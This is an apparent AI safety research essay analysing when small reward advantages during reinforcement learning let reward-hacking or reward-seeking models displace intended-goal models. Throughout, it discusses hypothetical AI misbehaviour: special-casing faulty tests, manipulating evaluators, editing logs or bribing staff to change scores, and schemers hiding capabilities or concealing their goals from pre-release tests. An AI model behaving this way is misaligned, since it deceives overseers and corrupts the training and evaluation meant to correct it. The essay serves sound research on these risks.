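# How large a reward advantage must be to push training away from intended-goal models

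## What is being compared, and which quantities matter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task. A grading process gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, to make the model better at answering questions, writing software or carrying out long tasks. The reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. A grader can miss a flaw or mark correct work as wrong, and when it does, a model that does what its developers intended may earn less reward than a model that does whatever scores well.

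If an intended-goal model earns much less reward than a competing model on every task, few people would expect it to last through training. The outcome is harder to predict when the shortfall is only half a percent, or when it is large but occurs in one task out of a hundred. Whether training then replaces the intended-goal model with its competitor depends on several separate quantities that are easy to confuse.

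### How a reward changes a model

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. For a chatbot, an episode may be one reply. For a coding agent, it may be an hour of reading files, editing them and running programs, with a single score at the end. An episode need not match one transcript. If developers score a model's check of its own work separately from the work, the check is a separate episode. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models will fake good behaviour during training, similarly distinguishes the "intuitive episode", which is whatever unit developers chose to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", which is the stretch of time over which training actually pressures the model to optimize.

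The reward signal is the set of scores that reaches the training algorithm. The scores may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. The algorithms are the same either way. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert reduces the policy gradient update to a product of two factors (the "policy" is the model, seen as a set of probabilities over possible outputs). The first is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make a sampled output more likely, and the second is a number for how good that output was. A positive number makes the output more likely and a negative number makes it less likely. The number is usually the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for the same task, and practitioners call the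 result the advantage of that attempt.

The update uses only attempts the model has made, so it does not directly reinforce a trick that would have scored perfectly but never appeared in the sample.

Group normalization is one way of setting the baseline. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If seven of eight attempts earn 0.50 and one earns 0.51, the higher-scoring attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6. Its advantage would still be about 2.6 if it had earned 1.00, because the division cancels the size of the gap when nothing else in the group varies. But if ordinary variation gives the group a standard deviation of 0.3, a reward gap of 0.01 becomes an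 advantage gap of only about 0.03. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the attempt with the higher reward always receives the larger advantage, regardless of how the two compare on qualities that the reward leaves out.

The KL penalty limits all this movement. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. They subtract from the reward a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. Making a behaviour common when the reference model almost never produces it therefore brings a large penalty. However, Lambert reports that many training set-ups for reasoning models omit the penalty.

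### The two kinds of model

An intended-goal model acts on the goal its developers meant to train, even where another action would score higher. A signal-exploiting model does whatever earns high reward, even where that departs from what the developers intended. Some signal-exploiting models are reward-seekers, which reason explicitly about the grading process and aim at reward. Others have habits that happen to earn reward. Redwood Research draws the same distinction when it counts a rote habit of hardcoding answers to faulty tests as reward hacking but excludes it from its family of reward-seeking motivations.

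Much of the literature uses four classes from Carlsmith, which do not line up neatly with this pair. He defines them by the "specified goal", roughly what the reward process rewards, or would reward in situations that never came up in training. If training rewards getting gold coins, then getting gold coins is the specified goal. A training saint pursues the specified goal directly. A reward-on-the-episode seeker cares about the reward itself. A schemer also aims at reward during training, but in order to gain power later. A misgeneralized non-training-gamer has picked up some other goal, such as getting gold things in general, and ignores the grading process. It scores as well as the saint as long as coins are the only gold things around.

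The definition follows what training rewards, although the word "specified" suggests the developers' specification. Carlsmith notes that a training saint can be misaligned if the developers misspecify the goal. So when a grader has errors, a training saint may well be a signal-exploiting model, since the process rewards those errors too. An intended-goal model then counts as a misgeneralized non-training-gamer, because its goal differs from the one that training rewards and it ignores the grading. The saint and the intended-goal model coincide only when the grader is error-free. Alternatively, one could treat errors as faults in the reward process and keep the developers' aim as the specified goal. Carlsmith leans that way when he says that the helpfulness and honesty which raters approve of are a more natural candidate than the approval, though he also says that the line quickly blurs. Sorting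 models by what they do when the grader is wrong avoids the dispute.

A schemer scores like a reward-seeker while it plays along, so the two can be grouped together when comparing rewards. But a schemer may give up reward at chosen moments, for instance by hiding a capability, and would then earn slightly less. Carlsmith also expects real models to have mixed motivations. If so, training shifts the proportions of the mixture, and one kind of model "replaces" another when its motivations come to drive most of the behaviour.

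### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a coding agent is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its instructions are to return the mean of the two middle values when the list has an even number of entries. The grader runs twenty tests and gives a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise.

In most episodes the tests are right, so both kinds of model write a correct function and earn a reward of 1. Training on these episodes therefore favors neither kind.

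Suppose one test is wrong. Its expected answer for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2, but the instructions require 2.5. The intended-goal model follows the instructions, fails that test and receives a reward of 0. The signal-exploiting model reads the test file, adds a special case for that list and receives 1, so the gap is 1.0. This is a divergent episode, one in which the two kinds of model would receive different expected reward. The special case is an exploit, a behaviour that scores well because of an error in the reward signal. If the grader had instead rewarded the fraction of tests passed, the same faulty test would have produced scores of 0.95 and 1.00, a gap of only 0.05.

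Tests can also be too weak. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies "accepted errors", such as code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. The grader gives a reward of 1 for either an accepted error or a correct solution, so an intended-goal model that always solves the task gets as much reward as a model that exploits the weak tests. It falls behind only on tasks it sometimes fails. If it solves a hard problem in 60% of attempts while a table of memorized answers passes every time, the gap in expected reward is 0.4. The paper's analysis assumes that the grader never rejects correct work, so it covers weak tests but not the faulty median test. An episode is divergent, then, when the models' expected rewards differ. If two models have the same expected reward, the training algorithm has no basis for favoring either, even if they behave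 quite differently and one behaves badly.

### Frequency, gap and average advantage

Let f be the share of training episodes that are divergent, and let the reward gap δ be the difference in expected reward between the signal-exploiting and the intended-goal model within a divergent episode. Averaged over all episodes, the signal-exploiting model is ahead by

Δ = f × δ

which is the average advantage. It compares two kinds of model, unlike the advantage of a single attempt in the update rule.

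δ is itself an average, and probably over very uneven material. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants exploits in test environments on purpose, found that reading a planted solution file reliably raised models' win rates, while bugs in an environment's logic sometimes gave a clear boost and sometimes a weak or inconsistent one. A clumsy exploit can even lose reward. The size of δ also depends on the units. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this warning about a related quantity, the difference between a model's measured score and its true performance, which changes whenever somebody rescales the score or adds a constant to it. With Δ the constant cancels, because both models face the same grader, but the scale does not. All the figures here put reward between 0 and 1.

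Two training runs can have the same Δ with different f and δ. In one, 1% of tasks have a faulty test, and exploiting it raises the pass rate on those tasks by 50 percentage points, so f = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.005. In the other, reward on half of all tasks is slightly higher for a habit the developers never wanted, such as writing long comments, so f = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and Δ is again 0.005. Over 10,000 episodes, the signal-exploiting model collects 50 extra units of reward in both runs.

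The two runs will still differ in ways that Δ, though a useful summary, does not capture. With rare faulty tests, reward does not distinguish the two models in 9,900 of the episodes but distinguishes them strongly in the other 100. A model might also learn to cheat only when it sees a faulty test and behave as before otherwise. With frequent excess reward, the models' rewards differ by 0.01 in each of 5,000 episodes. Ordinary variation can hide a difference that small, and group normalization can magnify it if the attempts are otherwise alike.

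Developers cannot determine f from their training logs, either. Moya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the complete record of prompts, responses and grader decisions looks statistically the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. To find out, developers need information from outside the grader, such as an audit that establishes whether an accepted response is correct.

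### What the advantage has to overcome

A positive Δ pushes training towards the signal-exploiting model, but a low starting probability, inductive bias and noise can hinder that shift.

The starting probability, p0, is how often the exploit, or the disposition behind it, appears before reinforcement learning begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) illustrates the effect of a low p0. Its experiments trained a model against an AI judge, without a KL penalty, for 300 GRPO steps. Each step had 32 problems with 8 attempts per problem, for a total of 76,800 attempts. In one run, which the experimenters had not seeded with the exploit they were tracking, only 5 of those attempts used it. Exploitation never met the criterion for taking off, which was a 5-point rise over the starting rate at two consecutive evaluations. At most 5 of the 9,600 groups of attempts contained the exploit, so the reward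 had few chances to reinforce it.

Such numbers are easier to work with as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because repeated multiplications become additions. Even odds are 0 on this scale, and 5 in 76,800 is about −9.6.

The exploit and the disposition can have quite different starting probabilities. An agent may special-case a test once in a thousand attempts without being anything like a reward-seeker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, p0 for a reward-seeking disposition depends on how readily pre-training produces such a character, which is much harder to measure than counting special cases in code.

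Inductive bias is a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that earn the same reward. It can even outweigh a difference in reward. Carlsmith compares this to scientists preferring a simpler theory that fits the data a little worse. The bias does not necessarily favour the intended goal. Redwood Research argues that training may reinforce reward-seeking because it is a simple goal that applies in every context, in which case the bias would favour the signal-exploiting model. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how much room training leaves for models that earn less reward than they could, though he admits he cannot define it very precisely.

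Noise comes from sampling. Lambert explains that each update is based on a set of attempts that is often small, so its direction varies a good deal between batches, and varies more when rewards are mostly 0 or 1. With a pass/fail grader and a 50% pass rate, the standard deviation of a single reward is 0.5, fifty times a reward gap of 0.01. Chance can also make a behaviour more or less common regardless of its reward, which is called drift. A rare exploit can disappear from the sample this way before its higher reward has had much effect.

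Whether a given Δ is large enough depends on the amount of training. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one and observes that if each training step can halve the field, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the odds. He made up the ratio, and halving is a generous assumption, but the same arithmetic works in either direction and for any rate. Odds of 2^100 to one are about 69 units of log-odds. A pressure that multiplies the odds by only 1.001 at each step needs some 69,000 steps to overcome them. That is a small part of a run with a million updates, a figure for a very large model that Carlsmith reports from an informal conversation. Over 300 steps, the same pressure would raise the odds by about a third.

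## Arguments about whether a small advantage decides the outcome

Researchers have mostly argued qualitatively about whether a small reward advantage is enough to lead training to a different model. They rarely give values for f or δ, but most of their arguments hold only if those quantities fall within a certain range.

### Cotra's argument from evaluator error

Ajeya Cotra sets out the case for the higher-scoring model in the *Appendices* (2022) to a long essay on AI takeover. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with human feedback and automatic checks supplying the reward. Alex understands that it is in training and can predict its evaluators well. In Cotra's terms, a reward-seeker that uses such knowledge is "playing the training game". Her argument has four steps:

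1. Evaluators make mistakes, and a well-informed model can predict some of them.
2. Where they err, an answer that looks good to them earns more than an answer that is good.
3. So a model that is honest except in those places outscores one that is honest everywhere.
4. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps towards higher reward, arrives at the higher-scoring model.

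Cotra mainly argues that evaluators' errors would survive better training. The company could appoint evaluators who know more than the person Alex is talking to, with sixth graders judging what it tells third graders, ninth graders judging what it tells sixth graders, and so on. But the chain ends with the best evaluators the company can find, and Alex could act in every episode as though they were judging. If the medieval Catholic Church had trained a model with its finest scholars as judges, complete honesty would still not have earned the most reward. A wider mix of evaluators would leave Alex less sure whose errors to exploit. Cotra grants that it might then behave better much of the time, but she expects tactics such as flattery to work on nearly everyone. Staged opportunities to cheat, with a large penalty for taking them, would deter some cheating, including some that nobody would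 have caught.

On this account, each measure lowers either f, the share of episodes in which errors survive, or δ, the reward those errors are worth, but none brings their product, Δ, to zero. This shows that Δ is positive but not how large it is. If errors survived in one episode out of 10,000 and were worth 0.1 there, Δ would be 0.00001. The first three steps would still hold, but the argument would depend entirely on the fourth.

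Cotra puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects the view that a small reward advantage decides the outcome. She writes that expecting a powerful model not to play the training game means claiming to understand a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the optimum. It would shift her view if researchers showed that a pre-trained model recognizes red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, and correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead. They would have to do this many times, in different domains.

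### Whether gradient descent can reach the exploit

One commenter on her essay proposed a shortfall of this kind. Gradient descent is a local search, so it reaches a new behaviour through small changes, each of which has to raise the reward. If skills also grow gradually, a model that manipulates its evaluators well must once have manipulated them badly, fooling careless evaluators but not careful ones. A company that mixes in careful evaluators and penalizes failed manipulation can make the clumsy version score worse than no manipulation at all. Training then never reaches the skilled version, however well it would have scored. The commenter saw no such barrier on the way to a straightforwardly helpful model.

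The reward gap δ is negative when a model is not yet skilled at an exploit. Suppose an intended-goal model solves a hard problem in 60% of attempts. An exploit that earns 1 with probability s, and otherwise earns 0, has a reward gap of s − 0.6, so training discourages it until it works more than 60% of the time. If evaluators gave −1 for a failed exploit, the gap would be 2s − 1.6 and the threshold would rise to 80%.

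Other commenters found two weaknesses in this argument. Skills can grow continuously but very fast, especially in a model with memory, which learns a good deal between parameter updates. A model can also acquire a skill without using it for manipulation. In one scenario, Alex learns to understand people and speak persuasively through legitimate work, such as clearing up scientific misunderstandings. It occasionally considers deceiving its evaluators but refrains, correctly judging that they would probably catch it. It starts only when it is skilled enough for its first attempts to succeed, so it skips the stage of failed attempts that training would have penalized. The scenario assumes that Alex is already trying to get reward, so it explains how a reward-seeking model could get past the barrier but not how the model came to seek reward.

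The locality reply is even weaker for language models, because before reinforcement learning they are pre-trained on text about unit tests, grading and reinforcement learning itself. A model that can write the median function can also write the couple of lines that special-case the faulty test. Those lines work the first time the model tries them, so s is close to 1 from the start. The barrier remains for exploits that need skilled concealment. Cotra's examples include editing the logs that evaluators read and bribing an employee to change the scores. She considers these more speculative than exploiting evaluators' biases, partly because discovery would bring a large penalty. Locality therefore protects an intended-goal model mainly against bold exploits, but a small Δ can come just as easily from minor ones.

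### Reward against simplicity, speed and counting

Even if training can reach the exploit and the exploit earns slightly more reward, the intended-goal model could survive if inductive bias favours it strongly enough. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a property such as simplicity might matter. It might increase reward, because a simpler goal takes up fewer of the network's parameters and leaves more for the task. The reward comparison would then already include the benefit of simplicity and would decide the outcome, apart from noise and slack. Alternatively, simplicity might be an extra criterion, an inductive bias that operates alongside reward.

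In a footnote he compares the second possibility to buying a house. The buyer uses a process that optimizes "very hard and directly for the cheapest house", but other, poorly understood criteria also have some influence. He asks whether someone predicting the purchase should look at the prices or the other criteria, and answers, "My current feeling is: price."

This clearly states that reward should usually weigh more, but it helps little when the difference in reward is small. Carlsmith stipulates that the buyer optimizes very hard but doesn't say how far apart the prices are. Price is a good guide when one house costs half as much as another, but a liking for large windows could easily decide the sale when the prices differ by half a percent. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested to Carlsmith that holding the bias fixed and comparing rewards addresses the same question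 as holding the reward fixed and comparing biases, if one gets the constants right. Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant. If Hubinger is right, though, judging a small Δ requires those constants, and the footnote doesn't give them.

He does put figures on simplicity, in response to the argument that schemers have an edge because almost any long-term goal will do for a schemer, including a very simple one. A trillion-parameter model, he reasons, uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty and has at least 10,000 such concepts, so each takes up no more than about a million parameters. But a capable model needs these concepts anyway to understand its situation, so a simpler goal can save only on the parameters that point the model's motivation at a particular concept. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to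 pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Much the same reasoning should apply when comparing a model that follows instructions with one that seeks reward, since both have to understand instructions and grading.

A 50-bit simplicity advantage would matter little if it only helped by increasing reward, since 50 spare parameters in a trillion can add almost nothing, but it could be decisive if training favors simplicity as a separate criterion. For example, if the probability of training selecting a goal halved with each extra bit of complexity, the simpler goal would start with odds of 2^50 to one, or about 35 in natural log-odds. Carlsmith attributes a similar assumption to Hubinger but does not take it for granted.

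A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should score well now, which slows it down. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of having a simpler goal. He is also tempted to think both effects are too small to matter, except perhaps early in training, when a weak model has little capacity to spare.

A reward-seeker needs less extra reasoning, but it may still have to work out what the grader wants in every episode, including the many in which the answer is simply to do the task. Let c be the reward it loses in an ordinary episode as a result, through wasted time or distraction. Ordinary episodes then become divergent too, with a gap of −c. If f and δ still refer only to the episodes with grading errors, the average advantage is f × δ − (1 − f) × c. With f = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, losing about 0.005 per ordinary episode is enough to cancel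 the advantage.

Counting arguments bear more on the starting odds than on the reward. In the strict version, training will probably produce a schemer because far more schemers than non-schemers would score well in training. Carlsmith cannot yet make sense of that step, because it treats every individual model as equally likely. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat Mexican even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith keeps a looser version, in which the variety of routes to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously. One could similarly argue that there are many ways to exploit a grader and few ways to do what its designers meant. Even if that is true, it doesn't give a value for p0 without an account of which models training a neural network is likely to produce.

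### Fitness as one factor among several

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, combines reward and bias in one framework. The framework is about cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that affect its actions, ranging from a habit of closing brackets to a desire for reward. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it, which could be measured, for example, by removing the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of those actions change. A pattern is fit if the behaviour it produces causes training to increase its influence. Which patterns have the most influence after training depends on their fitness and on "implicit priors", which cover everything else that makes a pattern likely, such as simplicity or habits from pre-training.

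The essay's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. As with the faulty median test, an agent that wants only to pass the correct tests misses some of this reward, so the motivations developers intend are generally not maximally fit. Reward-seekers, schemers and "kludges" (bundles of narrower drives that together produce high reward) can all be maximally fit.

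So far this agrees with Cotra. But Mallen and Shlegeris treat the shortfall as one factor that makes a motivation less likely, and say explicitly that it does not rule the motivation out. They draw a rough analogy with Bayesian inference, where a hypothesis that fits the latest evidence slightly worse can remain the most probable if its prior probability was high enough.

They also expect training to stop well short of the optimum. They think many current models finish reinforcement learning without engaging in some forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them. This partly meets Cotra's challenge to name a way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. How much protection it gives depends on how rare the exploit is and how many attempts the model makes. An exploit that appears once in a million attempts has about a 10% chance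 of appearing in 100,000 attempts and is almost certain to appear in ten million.

The essay suggests that an intended motivation might also survive if a less influential set of unintended drives makes up for the reward it loses. Suppose that 1% of tasks have a faulty test and that exploiting it gains a full point of reward, so Δ is 0.01. If the agent develops a habit of special-casing such tests, and the habit recovers 90% of the lost reward, a complete reward-seeker is only 0.001 ahead of an agent with this mixture of drives. The pressure on the main motivation therefore falls tenfold. The developers end up with an agent that follows instructions nearly everywhere and cheats on faulty tests.

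Mallen and Shlegeris also describe how this arrangement could fail. Training strengthens the general motivation to score well whenever the agent meets a kind of error for which it has no habit but can work out what would score well. A few narrow habits may therefore be enough if developers keep using the same handful of reward functions, but not if the errors keep changing. Cotra similarly predicts that a model that asks how to maximize reward should outperform one that follows fixed rules, by a margin that grows with how often the model meets something unfamiliar. A hundred copies of one faulty test and a hundred unrelated grading errors can have the same f and δ, but the unrelated errors probably reinforce general reward-seeking much more.

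One prior may favour the intended goal, since developers can make that goal very salient through written specifications, and pre-training on human text may help. A footnote adds that enough selection eventually overwhelms some priors, including those from pre-training, but not others. This difference matters a great deal when Δ is small, because a long enough run overcomes a fixed initial bias, while a bias that acts at every step can cancel the selection pressure indefinitely.

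Besides rewarding models in training, developers also select among them by testing them before release and going back to training if they dislike what they find. For example, they can credibly offer a model high reward for plainly harmful behaviour and see whether it accepts. A strict reward-seeker would accept, which would reveal its motives. Such testing favours intended-goal models, but it also favours schemers that are good enough at hiding their goals.

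Mallen and Shlegeris's framework assumes that one can compare motivations without tracing training step by step, but they describe a case where this fails. Early in training, a model tries an exploit, incurs a few penalties and stops, so it never tries a subtler version that would later have been rewarded. The outcome then depends on the order of early events, which a comparison of average rewards would not capture. Mallen and Shlegeris find this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible and say that, if it is real, their model will not help much. Path dependence can also work against the developers. An exploit that succeeds even once strengthens whatever inclination led to it, as Cotra notes, and a later penalty may not be enough to reverse that.

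In May 2026 Mallen named another omission that he considers more important, which is that models may come to reflect on their own motivations. This reflection might be the main influence on what those motivations become. A comparison of rewards during training would then describe only the motivations that models start with.

### Whether selecting for reward produces reward-seekers

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the idea that training on reward produces a model that wants reward. It focuses mainly on policy-gradient training. When an agent is rewarded for putting trash in a can, the update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the agent was not thinking about reward when it acted, the update does not strengthen thoughts about reward.

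He argues that training need not favour reward-seekers just because it selects for high reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue genetic fitness as such. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the best policy, but only under conditions that real training does not meet. A real agent will not try every action, just as most people never travel across the world to find out how rewarding cocaine is.

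A reply in the comments argued that getting reward and completing the task come under equal selection pressure only as long as they coincide. Unless developers are extremely careful with the reward signal, the two will sometimes diverge, and a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward will then outscore a policy of trying to complete the task. Turner's claim of equal selection holds exactly if f = 0. If f is above 0, selection favors the reward-seeking policy by f × δ, which may or may not be enough to decide the outcome.

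Turner responded that an agent may never collect the extra reward. He imagined an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and is then put in a maze with a blueberry that gives 100. The agent avoids the blueberry because it foresees that getting it would change what it seeks, so training never reinforces getting blueberries. Another commenter objected that an agent with enough foresight to predict the update would also predict the higher reward and go for it. They disagree about whether such an agent would use its foresight to protect its current goals or to collect reward, and making the blueberry's reward larger would not settle that disagreement.

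The later *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) makes a narrower claim, that a policy from current reinforcement learning methods does not necessarily act to maximize the reward function. Cotra could accept that and still worry. In December 2025 Turner gave up one of his original reasons, that agents would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. Language models learn the concept in pre-training, so later training can strengthen thoughts about reward. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. He also pointed out that his essay had never concerned hardcoding answers to tests, which requires no desire for reward. An intended-goal model could therefore lose to a signal-exploiting one even if everything he now claims is true.

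### Which disagreements are about numbers

Cotra, Mallen and Shlegeris agree that grading errors favour signal-exploiting models, but they disagree about how much other factors matter, which is a quantitative question. An experimenter could plant errors in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of episodes, hold the bias fixed, and see at what error rate the intended behaviour is lost. The locality reply depends on how often a model's first attempts at an exploit succeed, and the protection from unexplored exploits depends on p0 and the length of training. Experimenters can also measure part of path dependence by repeating a run with different random seeds and counting how often the result changes.

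The dispute over what training selects is a different kind of dispute. Suppose an agent has just received a reward of 1 for special-casing the faulty median test. The update might strengthen a narrow habit of special-casing odd tests, or a general desire for reward. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a third possibility in a footnote, that the agent might come to believe the developers want hardcoded answers. All three types of agent earn 1 in this episode, so there is no reward gap between them. A larger f or δ would increase the pressure to drop the original behaviour, but more copies of this episode would not determine which of the three replaces it.

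The three would behave differently elsewhere. If the developers convinced the agent that they did not want hardcoded answers, the agent with the mistaken belief should stop, while a reward-seeker would continue wherever hardcoding still earned reward. The instructions given during training also matter because they affect what the agent believes the developers want. Inoculation prompting changes those instructions to match what the grader rewards, for example by telling the agent to make the tests pass by any means. An agent that follows instructions then writes the special case too, and earns the same reward as one that exploits the signal, even though the test is still wrong.

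## Calculating how fast an advantage compounds

Even a tiny reward advantage acts at every training step, so its total effect depends on the number of steps and how their effects combine. A model with only two behaviours is enough to calculate this. Suppose the model uses an exploit with probability p and otherwise does what its developers intended. The exploit earns Δ more reward, averaged over all episodes. The calculations replace each update with its long-run average, which ignores sampling noise. The results illustrate how these quantities relate but do not forecast any particular training run.

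The calculation also requires a step size, η, which sets how far one training step moves the model's log-odds per unit of reward advantage. It depends on the learning rate, batch, optimizer and network, so it can't be read directly from a configuration file. The research group Geodesic, in its notes on a toy model of reinforcement learning, points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the step size. How fast an advantage compounds therefore depends on the product ηΔ, where Δ is the reward advantage.

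### Constant growth in log-odds

One simple training rule multiplies each behaviour's probability by e^(η × reward) at every step, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling affects both behaviours equally and cancels out of the odds:

new odds = old odds × e^(ηΔ)

Taking logarithms, the log-odds of the exploit rise by ηΔ per step, whatever p is. For small steps the same rule can be written as a rate of change in p:

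dp/dt = ηΔ p(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the population's average. The exploit's reward exceeds the model's average by (1 − p)Δ, and multiplying by p gives the formula.

The rule corresponds to the natural policy gradient, an algorithm that measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change. Ordinary gradient ascent uses the change in the parameters instead. A softmax policy gives each action an adjustable number, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for such a policy the natural gradient is identical to this multiplicative rule. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows the equivalence with the replicator equation.

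An exploit that starts at p0 = 0.0001 has log-odds of −9.2. It reaches half of all attempts when its log-odds reach 0, which takes about 9.2/(ηΔ) steps. With Δ = 0.005, which could come from a half-point gain on one task in a hundred, this is about 1,840/η steps. An exploit that starts a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, needs 13.8/(ηΔ) steps, only 50% more.

Inductive bias can be converted into training steps in the same way. A bias of 20 bits against the exploit means odds of about a million to one against it. Each bit is worth ln 2, or 0.69, units of log-odds, so 20 bits are 13.9 units, which an advantage of 0.005 overcomes in about 2,800/η steps. The 50 bits in Carlsmith's simplicity argument would take about 6,900/η steps at the same advantage. If the starting probability already reflects the bias, these figures are the total number of steps needed, not an addition to it.

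If the bias instead keeps acting during training, with strength b at each step, the log-odds rise by η(Δ − b) per step. When Δ is 0.005, a bias of 0.004 makes the shift take five times as many steps, and a bias of 0.005 stops it.

### Why a rare exploit starts slowly

Ordinary gradient ascent gives a very different answer. Let L be the exploit's log-odds, and let L itself be the parameter that training adjusts. The model's expected reward is the intended behaviour's reward plus pΔ. A small change in L changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the slope of expected reward with respect to L is Δp(1 − p). Each step moves L by η times that slope:

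change in log-odds per step = ηΔ p(1 − p)

Giving the two behaviours separate logits would double the rate, but this factor of two can be included in η. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao et al., 2020) derives the general version for any number of actions, in which each logit changes in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage.

To find the time to a majority, convert the rule into a rate of change in p, which is ηΔp²(1 − p)², and integrate from p0 to one half. The number of steps is

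[1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)] / (ηΔ)

At p0 = 0.0001 the first term is 10,000 and the others add about 17. The exploit therefore needs about 10,000/(ηΔ) steps, roughly a thousand times as many as under replicator dynamics. Nearly all of them come at the beginning:

| Rise in the exploit's probability | Replicator dynamics, steps × ηΔ | Ordinary policy gradient, steps × ηΔ |
|---|---|---|
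| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2.3 | 9,000 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.3 | 900 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 4.6 | 110 |

The delay comes from sampling. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts is reinforced only once in 10,000 attempts. The other 9,999 provide almost no signal against the intended behaviour, because the baseline is almost exactly the reward for that behaviour and their advantages are therefore close to zero. The natural gradient compensates by weighting each sample in inverse proportion to its probability. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction remains in a sampled replicator-style update but cancels out of the softmax policy gradient. The correction also increases variance, since a single chance sample of a one-in-10,000 behaviour can change the model a lot.

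Bias and rarity also add many more steps under the ordinary gradient than under replicator dynamics. Each extra bit against the exploit halves p0, which roughly doubles the number of steps under the ordinary gradient but adds only a fixed number under replicator dynamics. At Δ = 0.005, twenty bits take about 210 million/η steps under the ordinary gradient, compared with 2,800/η under replicator dynamics.

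The start can be slower still if the model has a third behaviour that is worse than both, such as failing the task. Failures lower the average reward, which gives the intended behaviour a positive advantage. If the intended behaviour is far more common than the exploit, its logit rises faster, so the exploit becomes less likely relative to it despite earning more. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, illustrate this with actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start at probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first concentrates on the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. Geodesic's simulations of faithful and hacking solutions show the same pattern. Under replicator dynamics, a third behaviour doesn't affect the odds between the other two, which still shift by ηΔ per step.

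Mei and Osband propose a modified update that reduces the weight of rare, below-average actions, and prove that it removes the trap near a suboptimal action. It would not help in the two-behaviour model, which has no worse third action to suppress. There, the modified update starts at the same speed as the ordinary one, because the exploit still has to appear before training can reinforce it.

### Which formula fits a language model

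Theory suggests that the algorithms developers use follow the ordinary gradient. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the average behaviour of GRPO and find the extra factor of p(1 − p). They recover replicator dynamics only when a penalty keeps each step close to the model from just before that step, which differs from a KL penalty towards a frozen reference model. Clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how much one update can change an output's probability, leaves the average dynamics unchanged if the steps are small.

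These derivations give each behaviour its own adjustable number. A language model uses the same parameters for everything, so an update on one attempt also changes what it does on other tasks. Suppose 1,000 tasks offer the same exploit. If a single disposition determines whether the model uses it, a success on any task raises the log-odds for all of them, and training proceeds about 1,000 times faster than it would if each task had separate log-odds.

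This kind of pooling increases η but does not remove the factor p. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that is a weighted mixture of complete policies, each covering all tasks. Under ordinary gradient ascent, each policy's logit changes at a rate equal to its weight times its advantage. A reward-seeking policy with a weight of 0.0001 would therefore still start slowly, even though each of its successes strengthens it on all tasks.

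Generalization can also remove the delay if training on other behaviours raises the exploit's probability. For example, a coding agent might be rewarded for reading test files to understand a task, and reading them makes it more likely to special-case a faulty test. If this spillover adds s to the exploit's log-odds, they rise by ηΔp(1 − p) + s in total. At p = 0.0001 and Δ = 0.005, the first term is 0.0000005η, so even a tiny spillover matters more than the exploit's own reward. The spillover can also be negative, if training on honest solutions makes the exploit less likely.

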